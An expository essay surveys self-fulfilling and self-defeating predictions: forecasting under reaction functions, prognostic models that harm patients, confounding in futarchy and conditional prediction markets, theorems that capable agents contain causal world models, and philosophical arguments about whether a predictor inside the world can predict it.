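The theorem does not apply if the reaction function jumps. Suppose a city closes its stadium whenever the announced probability of a riot reaches 0.5. The chance of a riot is 0.9 if the stadium stays open and 0.1 if it closes, so any probability the forecaster announces will be wrong, as it would be with an agent built to defy any announcement. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that critics such as Henshel thought real social reactions are rarely continuous, so that the theorem hardly ever applies. Others have objected that votes come in whole numbers, so a vote share cannot change smoothly. This matters less for a forecast like the one about the bill, because the probability of passing can take any value between 0 and 1.

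Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who can choose partly at random can succeed despite jumps. In the stadium example, she could toss a coin to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.50. Riots would then happen about half the time, which fits the average announcement. This is a weaker kind of accuracy, because riots would follow 90% of the announcements of 0.49 but only 10% of the announcements of 0.50.

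Even when a self-consistent prediction exists, finding it can be hard. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe her. If they believe her only partly, the reaction function changes, and so does the correct announcement. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of making an undisclosed prediction. That seems too optimistic, since an economist could understand a market very well without knowing how much its traders trust her.

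Perdomo's method requires less knowledge, because the forecaster can learn from the outcomes of her earlier announcements. But it relies on many similar cases in which people keep reacting the same way. A hospital may have thousands of such cases, while a newspaper predicting the vote on a particular bill has only one.

The 1954 proofs still shaped economics despite these doubts. In 1961 John Muth built on them in his theory of rational expectations, in which people's expectations match, on average, what the correct economic model predicts. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, Modigliani and Simon themselves viewed that theory negatively.

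### Several correct answers

There may also be more than one self-consistent prediction. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also see the answer, which will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. Suppose that announcing 0.1 makes the probability 0.1, and announcing 0.9 makes it 0.9. Announcing 0.8 is also self-consistent but unstable, because repeatedly correcting a slightly different number would lead away from 0.8. Whoever answers the founder cannot choose between these numbers by asking which is true, since each would be true once announced. Heitzig therefore calls picking one an act that affects what happens to the company.

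A bank run works similarly. A forecast that the bank will survive comes true if everybody believes it, and so does a forecast that it will fail. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a jam, "hermits". He finds that in a group of only trackers, a forecaster whom everyone believes can make a correct public prediction even when she could not have made a correct private one, because her announcement determines an outcome that was still open.

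A self-consistent forecast is not necessarily useful either. Suppose f(p) = 0.05 + 0.90p. The only self-consistent announcement is 0.5, which is no more informative than a coin toss. If the forecaster announced 0 instead, the event would happen 5% of the time, so she would be slightly wrong about the probability but close to the outcome in 95 cases out of 100. A common way to score forecasts is to count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then average the squared difference between the outcome and the announced number. Announcing 0 then has an error of 0.05, while announcing 0.5 has an error of 0.25, the worst of any announcement. Perdomo proves in general that a predictor can match the probabilities it brings about and still have the largest possible error of this kind.

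The example also shows two ways to forecast accurately. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call them learning, which means finding out how things are, and steering, which means pushing events towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Paying a forecaster only for accuracy therefore rewards steering as well as learning.

### What a good record shows

You can't tell from a forecaster's perfect record whether the forecasts influence events. Suppose one analyst studies accounts and predicts the failure only of banks that are already insolvent. Another picks sound banks at random but has so many followers that each warning starts a run. Every bank that either analyst names fails. Perdomo notes that someone who looks only at the outcomes of a self-consistent forecast might conclude that the forecaster is very good and has no influence.

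Biggs describes experiments that can separate a prediction's influence from the predictor's skill. Researchers pick some pupils at random, tell their teacher that these pupils have special promise, and compare their results with their classmates' at the end of the year. In pain research, doctors give some patients a painkiller openly and give it to others through a drip without telling them. If the patients who know feel less pain, the difference comes from their expectations. Such experiments may underestimate the effect, because participants often suspect deception.

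Economic historians cannot start bank runs at random, so they check whether a bank's earlier accounts and outside economic shocks would have predicted its failure. If not, a self-fulfilling panic becomes more plausible. This evidence is indirect, because the failure may have had a cause that the accounts left out.

### Medical predictions that come true

In medicine, the doctor is often the one who learns of a prediction and acts on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients most likely to survive six months. It builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and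 it stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most.

To see what happens to the model's record, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones (the numbers here are invented). When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. After the change, 60 of the first group still survive, but only 20 of the second do.

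The AUC, a common measure of a medical model, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71, so the model looks better even though twenty more patients have died.

A rise in the AUC can also result from better care. If the centre had previously treated nobody and then gave an effective treatment to the patients with the best prognosis, those patients would live longer and the gap between the groups would widen. If doctors instead use a model to find high-risk patients and treat them successfully, its AUC may fall, and a hospital that looked only at the AUC might abandon a model that was saving lives.

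Another measure, calibration, does reveal a change in the radiotherapy example. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. The centre's model still gives 40% to patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in simple settings like this one, a model calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either the doctors treat everyone as they did before, or they changed the treatment only for patients on whom it has no effect.

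But suppose engineers retrain the model on the new data. It will predict a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre will keep refusing them radiotherapy, and 20% of them will survive. The forecast will be self-consistent and stay calibrated, even though the centre is withholding a treatment that works.

The radiotherapy centre is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognostic scores to avoid giving some patients with small cell lung cancer treatment that the doctors expect to be futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, those patients may become less likely to survive. The machines may later improve enough to save such patients, but the hospital will not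 find out because it no longer uses ECMO to treat them.

A prediction can hide this kind of information even when it does not change who lives. Suppose doctors stop treating a patient because they expect him to die, and he would have died even with treatment. By Biggs's test, the prediction had no influence, since he would have died whatever the doctors predicted. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* still counts the case as self-fulfilling, because the prediction affected how he died. The doctors cannot learn from his death whether they were right to stop treatment, because without it he would have died even if it could have saved him.

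*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and studying patients who received treatment despite a poor prognosis. This would help, but those patients may not be typical. Doctors may have kept treating them because they looked stronger than their records suggested.

### Testing forecasters in secret

A skilled forecaster can also look bad because people act on the forecast. A teacher warns a student that she will fail an exam, so the student works harder and passes. In a 2026 essay, the legal scholar Saul Levmore applied this idea to the investor Warren Buffett. If Buffett says that private equity (investment in companies whose shares are not publicly traded) is overvalued, some investors will take their money out. Private equity firms then have less to spend, so they buy only the companies they think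 most promising, and their average return goes up. Buffett's warning now looks mistaken, although it may have been correct when he gave it. Levmore doubts that anyone could confirm this effect from market data, because so many other things affect returns.

He concludes that the way to measure a forecaster's skill is to test predictions that nobody hears or everybody ignores, or predictions of natural events that would happen regardless. The test needs many trials to rule out luck, and a check that the forecaster has not given different predictions to different audiences to show off only the ones that came true.

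Such a test measures only how well someone predicts events that the forecast does not affect. The correct forecast for the bill is 0.52 if it stays in a sealed envelope and 0.571 if a newspaper publishes it, and finding the second number requires knowing how legislators react to the published forecast. A secret test also does not show what will happen once people use the predictions. If the cancer centre had tested its model without showing doctors the results, the model would have passed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a trial that randomly chooses which doctors can see a model's predictions and compares how the two groups' patients fare.

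## How much causal knowledge a predictor needs, from 1948

A forecaster can pass a secret test without knowing why the events happen. Sailors used the moon to predict the tides long before Newton explained the connection. But in 1948 two philosophers of science argued that predicting an event takes the same knowledge as explaining it, which would mean that nobody could predict events well without knowing why they happen.

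### Explanation and prediction

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, began with a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops slightly at first because the glass tube warms before it and expands, leaving more room for the mercury. The mercury then rises fast because it warms too and expands much more than the glass.

Hempel and Oppenheim treated this explanation as a logical argument. Some of its premises are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. The others are particular facts, such as that the tube is glass and the water is hot. Together they imply that the mercury will drop and then rise. Anyone who knew the premises beforehand could have used the same argument to predict the mercury's movement. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore held that explanation and prediction differ only in whether we know that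 the event has happened. They thought an explanation was incomplete if it could not have served as a prediction. For example, a burst tyre does not fully explain why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

Hempel later separated two claims in this thesis. The first is that every full explanation could have served as a prediction. Michael Scriven attacked it in 1959 with the example of evolutionary biology, which explains how species arose but could not have predicted them. The second is that every prediction derived from laws and facts is also an explanation. This second claim would make causal knowledge necessary for prediction, but it has well-known counterexamples.

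The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, gives several examples of inference without explanation. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it. The length of a flagpole's shadow and the height of the sun are enough to calculate the pole's height, but the shadow does not explain that height. Astronomers can calculate that an eclipse took place from the positions of the sun, earth and moon a week afterwards, but those later positions do not explain why it happened. Sailors had a reliable rule connecting the moon with the tides, but no explanation of either.

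People can use the barometer rule to predict storms without knowing when it would fail. A defender of the thesis would therefore concede the point by answering that the rule fails when somebody jams the needle and so is not a genuine law.

Correlations are enough for prediction as long as whatever produced them keeps working in the same way. The connection between the moon and the tides held whatever sailors did. Other correlations depend on what people do, and can stop holding when people change their behavior.

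### A drug that goes with death

In an invented hospital, half of the patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. Among severe patients, 40% of those who take the drug die, against 50% of those who do not. Among mild patients, the figures are 5% and 10%. The drug therefore helps both groups. For 2,000 patients, the hospital's records look like this:

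| | Took the drug | Of these, died | Did not take it | Of these, died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 360 | 100 | 50 |
| Mild | 100 | 5 | 900 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 365 | 1,000 | 140 |

An oracle that has learned these records perfectly will report:

P(death | drug) = 0.365

P(death | no drug) = 0.14

Both answers are correct. An insurer who knows only that a patient takes the drug should expect a 36.5% chance of death. But the drug looks deadly only because doctors give it mostly to people who are already very ill. If severity is the only common cause of treatment and death, the interventional probabilities are averages over all patients, like the barometer's average over all days:

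P(death | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225

P(death | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30

Suppose the hospital's director asks the oracle, "What happens if patients take the drug?", hears 36.5%, and bans it. Deaths will rise from 505 to 600, whereas giving the drug to everyone would have reduced them to 450. The oracle answered about patients who happen to take the drug, but she wanted to know about patients who take it because of her decision.

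She could have asked about severe and mild patients separately. The oracle would have predicted 40% with the drug against 50% without it for severe patients, and 5% against 10% for mild patients, so she would have kept the drug. But she would have had to know that severity was the right thing to ask about.

The records alone do not contain this knowledge. Suppose the "severe" or "mild" column describes patients *after* treatment, "severe" means a dangerous complication that the drug causes, and doctors chose whom to treat by tossing a coin. Every number in the table could be the same, but the drug would actually raise the risk of death from 14% to 36.5%, and the director should ban it. Two hospitals with identical records can therefore need opposite decisions, and an oracle that has only the records cannot determine which hospital they came from.

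A change of policy would also make the oracle's predictions wrong. If the first hospital gave every patient the drug, 22.5% would die, but an oracle still using the old records would predict 36.5%.

### Betting on the results of a decision

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use betting markets to advise on decisions. He later called the government version futarchy. Voters would choose the goals, and the government would adopt the policies most likely to achieve them according to market prices.

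In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. In a conditional market, the organiser refunds all bets unless some condition holds. Tesla's board could open one market on the company's share price that counts only if the board fires Elon Musk, and another that counts only if it keeps him. The board could then choose the option with the higher predicted share price.

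In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that this would not work, because the markets estimate P(A | B) while the board needs P(A | do(B)). Suppose Musk is a slightly bad chief executive, and replacing him would raise the share price a little. But traders have heard a rumour that the board's chair hates him so much she would wreck the company to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, so traders expect a low share price in that case. Her hatred would be a common cause of the firing and the fall in price, as severity is a common cause of treatment and death.

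A writer called Anders_H had already made this point in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, and Hanson had discussed the problem since 1999. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson accepts that decision-makers want to know what each choice would cause, while the markets estimate what will follow if they make it. But he thinks the answers differ only when decision-makers use information that the prices do not reflect. He therefore recommends that insiders trade in the market, or that the organisation follow the prices.

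Dynomight replied with an example involving two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. When trading ends, the organiser tosses whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for B if other people might discover which way it lands. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

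Bolton Bailey set up this market on the prediction site Manifold, with the truth about coin B coming out a day before trading ended. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the site's newsletter, the price of B soon reached 90%. A short calculation shows why. Let α be the chance that the organiser ends up tossing the wrong coin, whichever kind B is. The fair price of B before the truth comes out is its chance of landing heads given that the organiser tosses it:

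price = 0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

If α is 0.5, the choice of coin is unrelated to the truth about B, and the price is 0.59. If α is 0, the price is 1. The price is 0.90 when α is about 0.14.

The high price did no harm in Bailey's market, because everyone knew what B was by the time trading ended. Dynomight then described a version in which the bias can last until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading ends, and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about B comes out. In about 100 of 200 such markets, trading ends first, and the organiser tosses B without knowing what it is and gets 59 heads. In the other 100, the truth comes out first, and the organiser tosses B only in the 59 cases where it always lands heads. That makes 118 heads in 159 tosses, so the fair price of B is 74%, well above the 60% for A.

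Choosing B over A lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here. But if B had only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, the same calculation would give 90 heads in 145 tosses, or 62%. If trading ended before the truth came out, the organiser would then toss a coin with a 45% chance of heads instead of one with a 60% chance.

### Whether markets can avoid the problem

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the prices in both coin markets are badly biased. He blames the new information that arrives after traders set a price and before somebody decides, and he advises avoiding that sequence. When nobody knows in advance when the decision will come, he would hold a separate market on three options (toss A, toss B, or wait) just before each possible decision time, so that no information could arrive between the price and the decision.

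Dynomight also proved that no payout rule can always make traders bid what they believe. Two traders might agree about everything that may happen if their bets count, and disagree only about how the coin would land if the organiser cancels the bets. Under any payout rule, they would expect the same winnings and so bid the same amount, even though they disagree about the coin's overall chance of landing heads. The proof assumes that traders bid while the final price might still fall low enough to cancel their bets. Hanson's remedy is meant to remove that uncertainty, so the theorem does not refute it. But the remedy requires an organisation to arrange for no relevant news to arrive between the last trade and the decision, which may not be practical.

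A commenter on Dynomight's post defended the markets differently. Suppose a cancer market includes the treatment "cut off the left leg", which would be a terrible idea without a rare test result. Traders can safely pay too much for it, since they will probably get a refund. But if the price rose so high that the patient might lose the leg, traders would sell. On this view, the prices of unlikely options are unreliable, but the top-priced option may still be the best. The coin market with a random ending shows that this defence can fail when the decision may come before news that traders expect.

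*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the problem remains even when the government follows the prices. Its main example is a proposal to build an enormous bronze bull in Times Square. Suppose the bull would lower national welfare by 10 points, and that welfare is otherwise 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, which are equally likely. If the government approves the bull in 80% of good times but only 20% of bad times, then expected welfare is 80 given approval and 60 given rejection. The markets therefore favour the bull by 20 points, although building it would lower welfare by 10. (These numbers are invented, but the model is the essay's.)

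The model assumes a link between approval and good times. If the government mechanically follows the final prices and traders can see them, traders learn nothing more about the economy from approval. The essay argues that traders could create the link themselves. If they all expect approval only in good times, those with good economic news will buy approval contracts, which will make approval more likely. This could happen, but there is little evidence that it does. In the 2000s Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like particular car features, and contracts on the unpopular features traded too high. Perhaps traders assumed that Ford would test only features with some promise. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz, the economists who studied the markets, learned that Ford may have cancelled some bets that should have paid nothing, which would produce the same pattern.

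Manifold's newsletter calls the coin market an artificial case and compares it to gerrymandering, which is a problem for democracies but hardly a reason to abandon them. It also reports that traders on the site used conditional markets to choose moves in a rock-paper-scissors match and won 4–3. This is weak evidence, because random play would win such a match half the time.

Choosing at random would remove the common cause. Hanson describes an organisation that rolls two dice and, if both show a one, tosses a coin to decide whether to change a policy. Traders who bet only on those cases have to estimate P(outcome | do(change)), because only the coin toss determines the decision. The disadvantage is that the organisation must sometimes set policy by coin toss.

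Randomising also solves the separate problem of dishonest bets. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) recounts how the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing the organisation to choose a worse option. Suppose the market gives option X a 40% chance of success and option Y an 80% chance. A trader knows that X's real chance is 70% and that Y's price is right. Correcting X's price alone earns her nothing, because the organisation will still choose Y and refund every bet on X. So she bets against Y until its price falls to 60%, and bets on X until its price reaches 70%. The organisation then chooses X and refunds her bets against Y, and she expects a profit on X.

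*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes the solution that Chen and colleagues found in 2014. It reports that honest predictions become the best strategy exactly when the organisation chooses at random, gives every option some chance, and corrects each score for that chance. If an option has a 1 in 100 chance, its score counts 100 times as much when that option is chosen. A trader then gains nothing by changing how likely each option is.

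Without this correction, rare random decisions encourage manipulation. The essay on the bronze bull gives an example in which bets count in only 1% of cases and officials follow the prices 80% of the time in the other 99%. A bad contractor that keeps its own price high would risk its money in 0.5% of cases and win the contract in 79%. It could stake about 158 times the contract's value before expecting a loss. Larger stakes in the cases that count should discourage this, but honest traders would also need enough money to cover them.

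In the blog post, Dynomight recommends treating conditional market prices like any other observational statistics, as one piece of evidence about what a decision might do, and does not recommend abandoning the markets.

### Coping with many interventions

The hospital director needed to know about one intervention. Someone who has to cope with many different interventions needs more causal knowledge. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that observes some facts, makes a decision and receives a score. The agent's regret is the difference between its expected score and the expected score of the best possible policy. They proved that an agent with low regret under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

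The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. A doctor who only sorts patients by risk satisfies this, but a doctor who treats them does not.
- The best decision depends on the environment. Otherwise the agent could do well while ignoring it.
- The variables in the model include every common cause, though the agent need not observe them all.
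- The agent does well under every *local* intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value, adding 5 to it, or turning "yes" into "no".

The agent knows which intervention has happened but cannot practise under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had some treatment. To judge their risk straight away, she must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

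If the agent's regret is zero, its decisions determine the causal graph of everything that influences its score, together with all the probabilities. If its regret is at most δ, they determine an approximate graph. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities shrink in proportion to δ, but the graph may omit some weak causal links. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which, for example, a variable changes how widely the outcomes vary without changing their average.

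The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a forecaster has to say "storm" or "calm" and scores 1 point if she is right. She sees no instruments, but she knows what interventions are in force. With probability q, someone lowers the air pressure, and otherwise someone prevents a storm. If r is the chance of a storm when someone lowers the pressure, the overall chance of a storm is qr. A perfect forecaster switches from "calm" to "storm" when qr passes 0.5. If she switches at q = 0.625, then

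r = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.80

Her choices reveal P(storm | do(low pressure)), although she never stated a probability. Repeating the exercise with the barometer's needle would show that no arrow runs from the needle to the storm. Richens and Everitt's algorithm uses many such switching points to reconstruct the whole graph. In 1,000 randomly generated simulations with two hidden variables, the reconstructed graphs became less accurate as the agents' regret increased.

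The theorem is less circular than it may sound. An agent that responds correctly to every intervention already has the answers to many causal questions, but those answers concern only which decision will score best. It is less obvious that they also determine how the hidden causes affect one another. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these interventions. These results show that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal diagram, but not that the agent stores anything resembling one.

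### Pursuing long goals

In the 2024 theorem, the agent's decision does not affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that do affect it, such as robots that carry out instructions. Its theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change, that the agent can see the current state, and that the agent's actions can eventually lead from any state to any other. The environment's *transition probabilities*, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that it moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.

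The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and on each one its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who knows how such an agent behaves can work out every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when n = 51 and about 0.053 when n = 201. Even an agent that fails often must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals at a fixed failure rate. That model may still contain little information about very rare transitions.

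In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, suppose a lever sometimes opens a gate, and a robot must aim for either at most 6 openings in 20 pulls or more than 6. Its first move must show which goal it has chosen. A capable robot picks the more likely goal. Repeating the choice with 7, 8 and so on in place of 6 shows where the robot switches goals. If it switches at around 14, the lever probably opens the gate about 70% of the time.

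Agents that pursue only one-step goals do not need such a model. Richens and colleagues proved that even optimal behaviour on these goals does not determine the transition probabilities. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, and it would choose the same one whether two actions had success rates of 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

A transition model gives the effects of the agent's own actions only. It need not include the causal relations between things that happen at the same time. Suppose a robot's state includes both the air pressure and a barometer reading that always matches it. A transition model can give the probability of each combination of pressure and reading an hour from now without specifying which causes the other. If the robot can jam the barometer's needle, the model must include the results of doing so. Otherwise, the robot can achieve all its goals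 without knowing which causes which.

### Predicting in a fixed environment

Neither theorem shows that a predictor needs causal knowledge if its environment stays the same. The 2024 theorem is about agents that cope with interventions and the 2025 theorem is about agents that pursue goals, but a predictor may do neither. Richens and Everitt give the example of a program that learns to predict a label, such as a disease, from features, such as symptoms. With enough data, it can learn exactly how often each label occurs with each set of features. It needs to know which causes which only if someone intervenes on one of them.

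The theorems do not show that such a predictor lacks a causal model either. Richens and Everitt describe a language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model nevertheless developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in the training data. The model had learned something that worked much like a causal model of the game.

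## Whether a perfect predictor can belong to the world it predicts, from 1964

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a predictor that, unlike those in the last section, had no gaps in its knowledge. It would know every force in nature and the position of every object at a single moment. From these it could calculate everything that follows, so it would know the future as clearly as the past.

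Laplace's picture assumes determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe at one time fix its state at every later time. A forecaster who works from Monday's facts can be infallible about Tuesday only if those facts determine what happens then. Laplace's example of a vast intelligence suggests the converse, that if the facts determine everything, a good enough calculator could predict everything. In the 1960s philosophers asked what would happen if the calculator were part of the universe and somebody could react to its predictions.

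### A chooser who copies the prediction

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described a person who wants above all to prove a predictor wrong. (The debate began before the paper came out. Suppes (1964), in *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, published a reply that he had read at a conference in May 1963.)

A prediction can change a person's behaviour even if the predictor never states it. When an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record, the driver can tell that the agent expects another crash, and may drive more carefully as a result. Scriven's chooser can work out the prediction himself, because he knows all the information the predictor has and has time to reason from it before he chooses. Suppose the information implies that he will order tea. He works this out and realises that the predictor has done the same.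 Since he cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about what he drinks, he orders coffee. So the information either implies something false about his choice or implies nothing about it.

The chooser could also pick at random, but a predictor who guessed among n drinks would still be right one time in n. If the chooser instead copied the prediction and did something else, the predictor would never be right.

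Scriven thought this was worse for the predictor than an ordinary self-defeating forecast, which she can protect by keeping it secret. He wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." But a prediction that the chooser can work out is in effect disclosed, because he learns it in time to react.

The predictor gains nothing by allowing for the chooser's contrariness and switching her prediction to "coffee". However many times she changes her mind, he reproduces her final prediction and orders something else. An onlooker who knows what she will predict may do better, unless the chooser wants to prove the onlooker wrong too. If one of them predicts tea and the other coffee, he can prove both wrong by ordering water.

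Scriven applied the argument even to a gadget that makes correct predictions by a method nobody understands. It may have a perfect record during a trial period. But once that record gives people good reason to trust the gadget, its readings become part of the available information, and a chooser who knows them will do the opposite of what they predict.

He did not conclude that the choice has no cause. He took determinism to mean that people can explain events afterwards, even if they could not have predicted them. This fits his earlier attack on Hempel's claim that every full explanation could have served as a prediction.

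### A lamp that needs no calculation

A simpler version of the problem involves no person or calculation. Suppose a lamp is wired to light if and only if the announced prediction is "dark". Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a similar box with a red and a green light and calls such a machine a counterpredictive device.

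If the predictor announces "dark", the lamp lights, and if she announces "light", it stays dark, so she is wrong either way. Letting her announce a probability would not help if the lamp lit whenever the announced chance of light was below 0.5, because the lamp's reaction would jump, like the city's in the stadium example.

Yet the predictor can easily know exactly what the lamp will do, as long as she does not announce that prediction to it. If she announces nothing, the lamp stays dark, so a sealed slip that reads "dark" will be right. If she plans to announce "dark", she can first seal a slip that reads "light", and that slip will be right too. Her plan is then a common cause of the slip and, through the announcement, of the light.

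### Who finishes calculating

In 1966 Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointed out that Scriven's argument needs both parties to finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, we learn only that she was too slow, and if the chooser does, he never finds out which drink to avoid. But the predictor has to allow for the chooser's calculations, and the chooser has to reproduce hers, so how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other can do.

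Suppose, as an invented rule, that the predictor and the chooser each need at least one more step than the other has in order to finish. If the predictor has x steps and the chooser has y, both can finish only if x ≥ y + 1 and y ≥ x + 1, which is impossible. A predictor with 1,000 steps can predict a chooser who has 900, but not one who has 1,100.

Lewis and Richardson accepted that for any chooser there could be a predictor able to finish its calculation, and that for any predictor there could be a chooser able to do the same. Scriven needed the stronger claim that a predictor and a chooser could both finish when working against each other. The sentence "each can in principle do enough" can express either claim. Confusing the two resembles the scope error about foreknowledge, in which one sentence can also express either a true claim or a doubtful one.

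Scriven might instead have let the chooser delay his decision until he had finished calculating, however long that took. Lewis and Richardson were willing to give the chooser any finite amount of calculation, but not to let him calculate without limit. If he can do that, so can the predictor, and if neither can finish before the other, both will calculate forever.

This is a good answer to Scriven, but it does not solve the problem of the lamp, because the lamp calculates nothing. The predictor's announcement would still be wrong, however long she spent on it.

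### Predicting from outside and from inside

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that determinism allows an observer outside the universe to predict everything in it, but does not allow a predictor inside the universe, which they call "embedded", to do the same. The two differ because an embedded predictor's report is itself a physical event, and so may help cause what it predicts.

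Let U₀ be the initial state of the universe, P the embedded predictor's announcement and A what the lamp does. Determinism means that U₀ fixes both:

P = g(U₀)

A = h(U₀)

An outside observer makes a separate prediction, P\*, which is not an event in the universe, so she can work out A and set P\* = A. The embedded predictor succeeds only if P = A. This condition adds a third equation but no third unknown, and since U₀ has already fixed P and A, nothing guarantees that they match.

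If 1 stands for "light" and 0 for "dark", the lamp follows A = 1 − P, so A and P never match. If U₀ leads the embedded predictor to announce "dark", the lamp will light, and the outside observer can foresee both the mistaken announcement and the light. The embedded predictor may foresee them too, but she still cannot make her announcement correct.

A predictor that is part of the world it predicts can often succeed because its influence on the event is negligible. An astronomer's calculations have some gravitational effect on Jupiter, but it is too small to affect the prediction. Other systems respond strongly to predictions and make them true. If the lamp lit when the predictor announced "light" and stayed dark otherwise, either announcement would be correct.

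People sometimes do what others predict and sometimes do the opposite. Someone may be happy to do as a neighbour predicts until she learns that he is using his predictions to manipulate her, and then do the opposite. Rummens and Cuypers call this "take-it-or-leave-it control" and suggest that it may be part of human freedom. It is compatible with determinism, since deterministic processes in her brain could produce both responses. But being unpredictable is not enough to make something free, as the lamp shows.

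Rummens and Cuypers therefore reject the step from "the facts determine the event" to "something inside the universe can correctly announce it".

### What an insider can find out

Ismael rejects an earlier step, the assumption that anything inside a deterministic universe could have all the information that Laplace's intelligence needs.

In Newton's physics, no list of past events, however long, guarantees what happens next, because there could be another object whose pull would change the outcome. The list guarantees the future only if we add "and there is nothing else", and a predictor inside the world cannot establish that by adding more items.

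Relativity makes the limit more definite, because nothing travels faster than light. Suppose somebody announces at 11:59 what the lamp will do at noon. A flash of radiation that starts 18 million kilometres away at 11:59 can reach the lamp at noon and might damage it. Nobody beside the lamp could have known about the flash at 11:59. For any future event, there are possible influences like this one that can reach the event but not the predictor beforehand. The complete state of the universe may still fix everything that happens, but Ismael argues that no place inside the universe receives all of that information in time to use it.

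This explains why no embedded predictor has Laplace's kind of certainty, but not why announcements to the lamp fail, since the predictor can see that she will be wrong without knowing about distant radiation. Ismael explains that failure separately, by pointing out that every calculation of what the lamp will do has to include the announcement, so the predictor would have to predict her own prediction. As soon as she settles on one, she has a reason to change it.

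The same thing can happen without any lamp. Suppose someone asks an oracle, "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" If it displays "yes", the answer is not "no", so "yes" is false. If it displays "no", the answer is "no", so it should have displayed "yes". If the question had "yes" in place of "no", either answer would be true.

### The halting problem

Victor Gijsbers thinks the paradox comes from the limits of computation. His argument, which Takács sets out in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, builds on Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem. Some programs eventually stop and others run forever. Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, which will happen.

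The proof works like the lamp. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. D runs forever if H predicts that the program stops, and stops if H predicts that it runs forever. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H cannot always be right.

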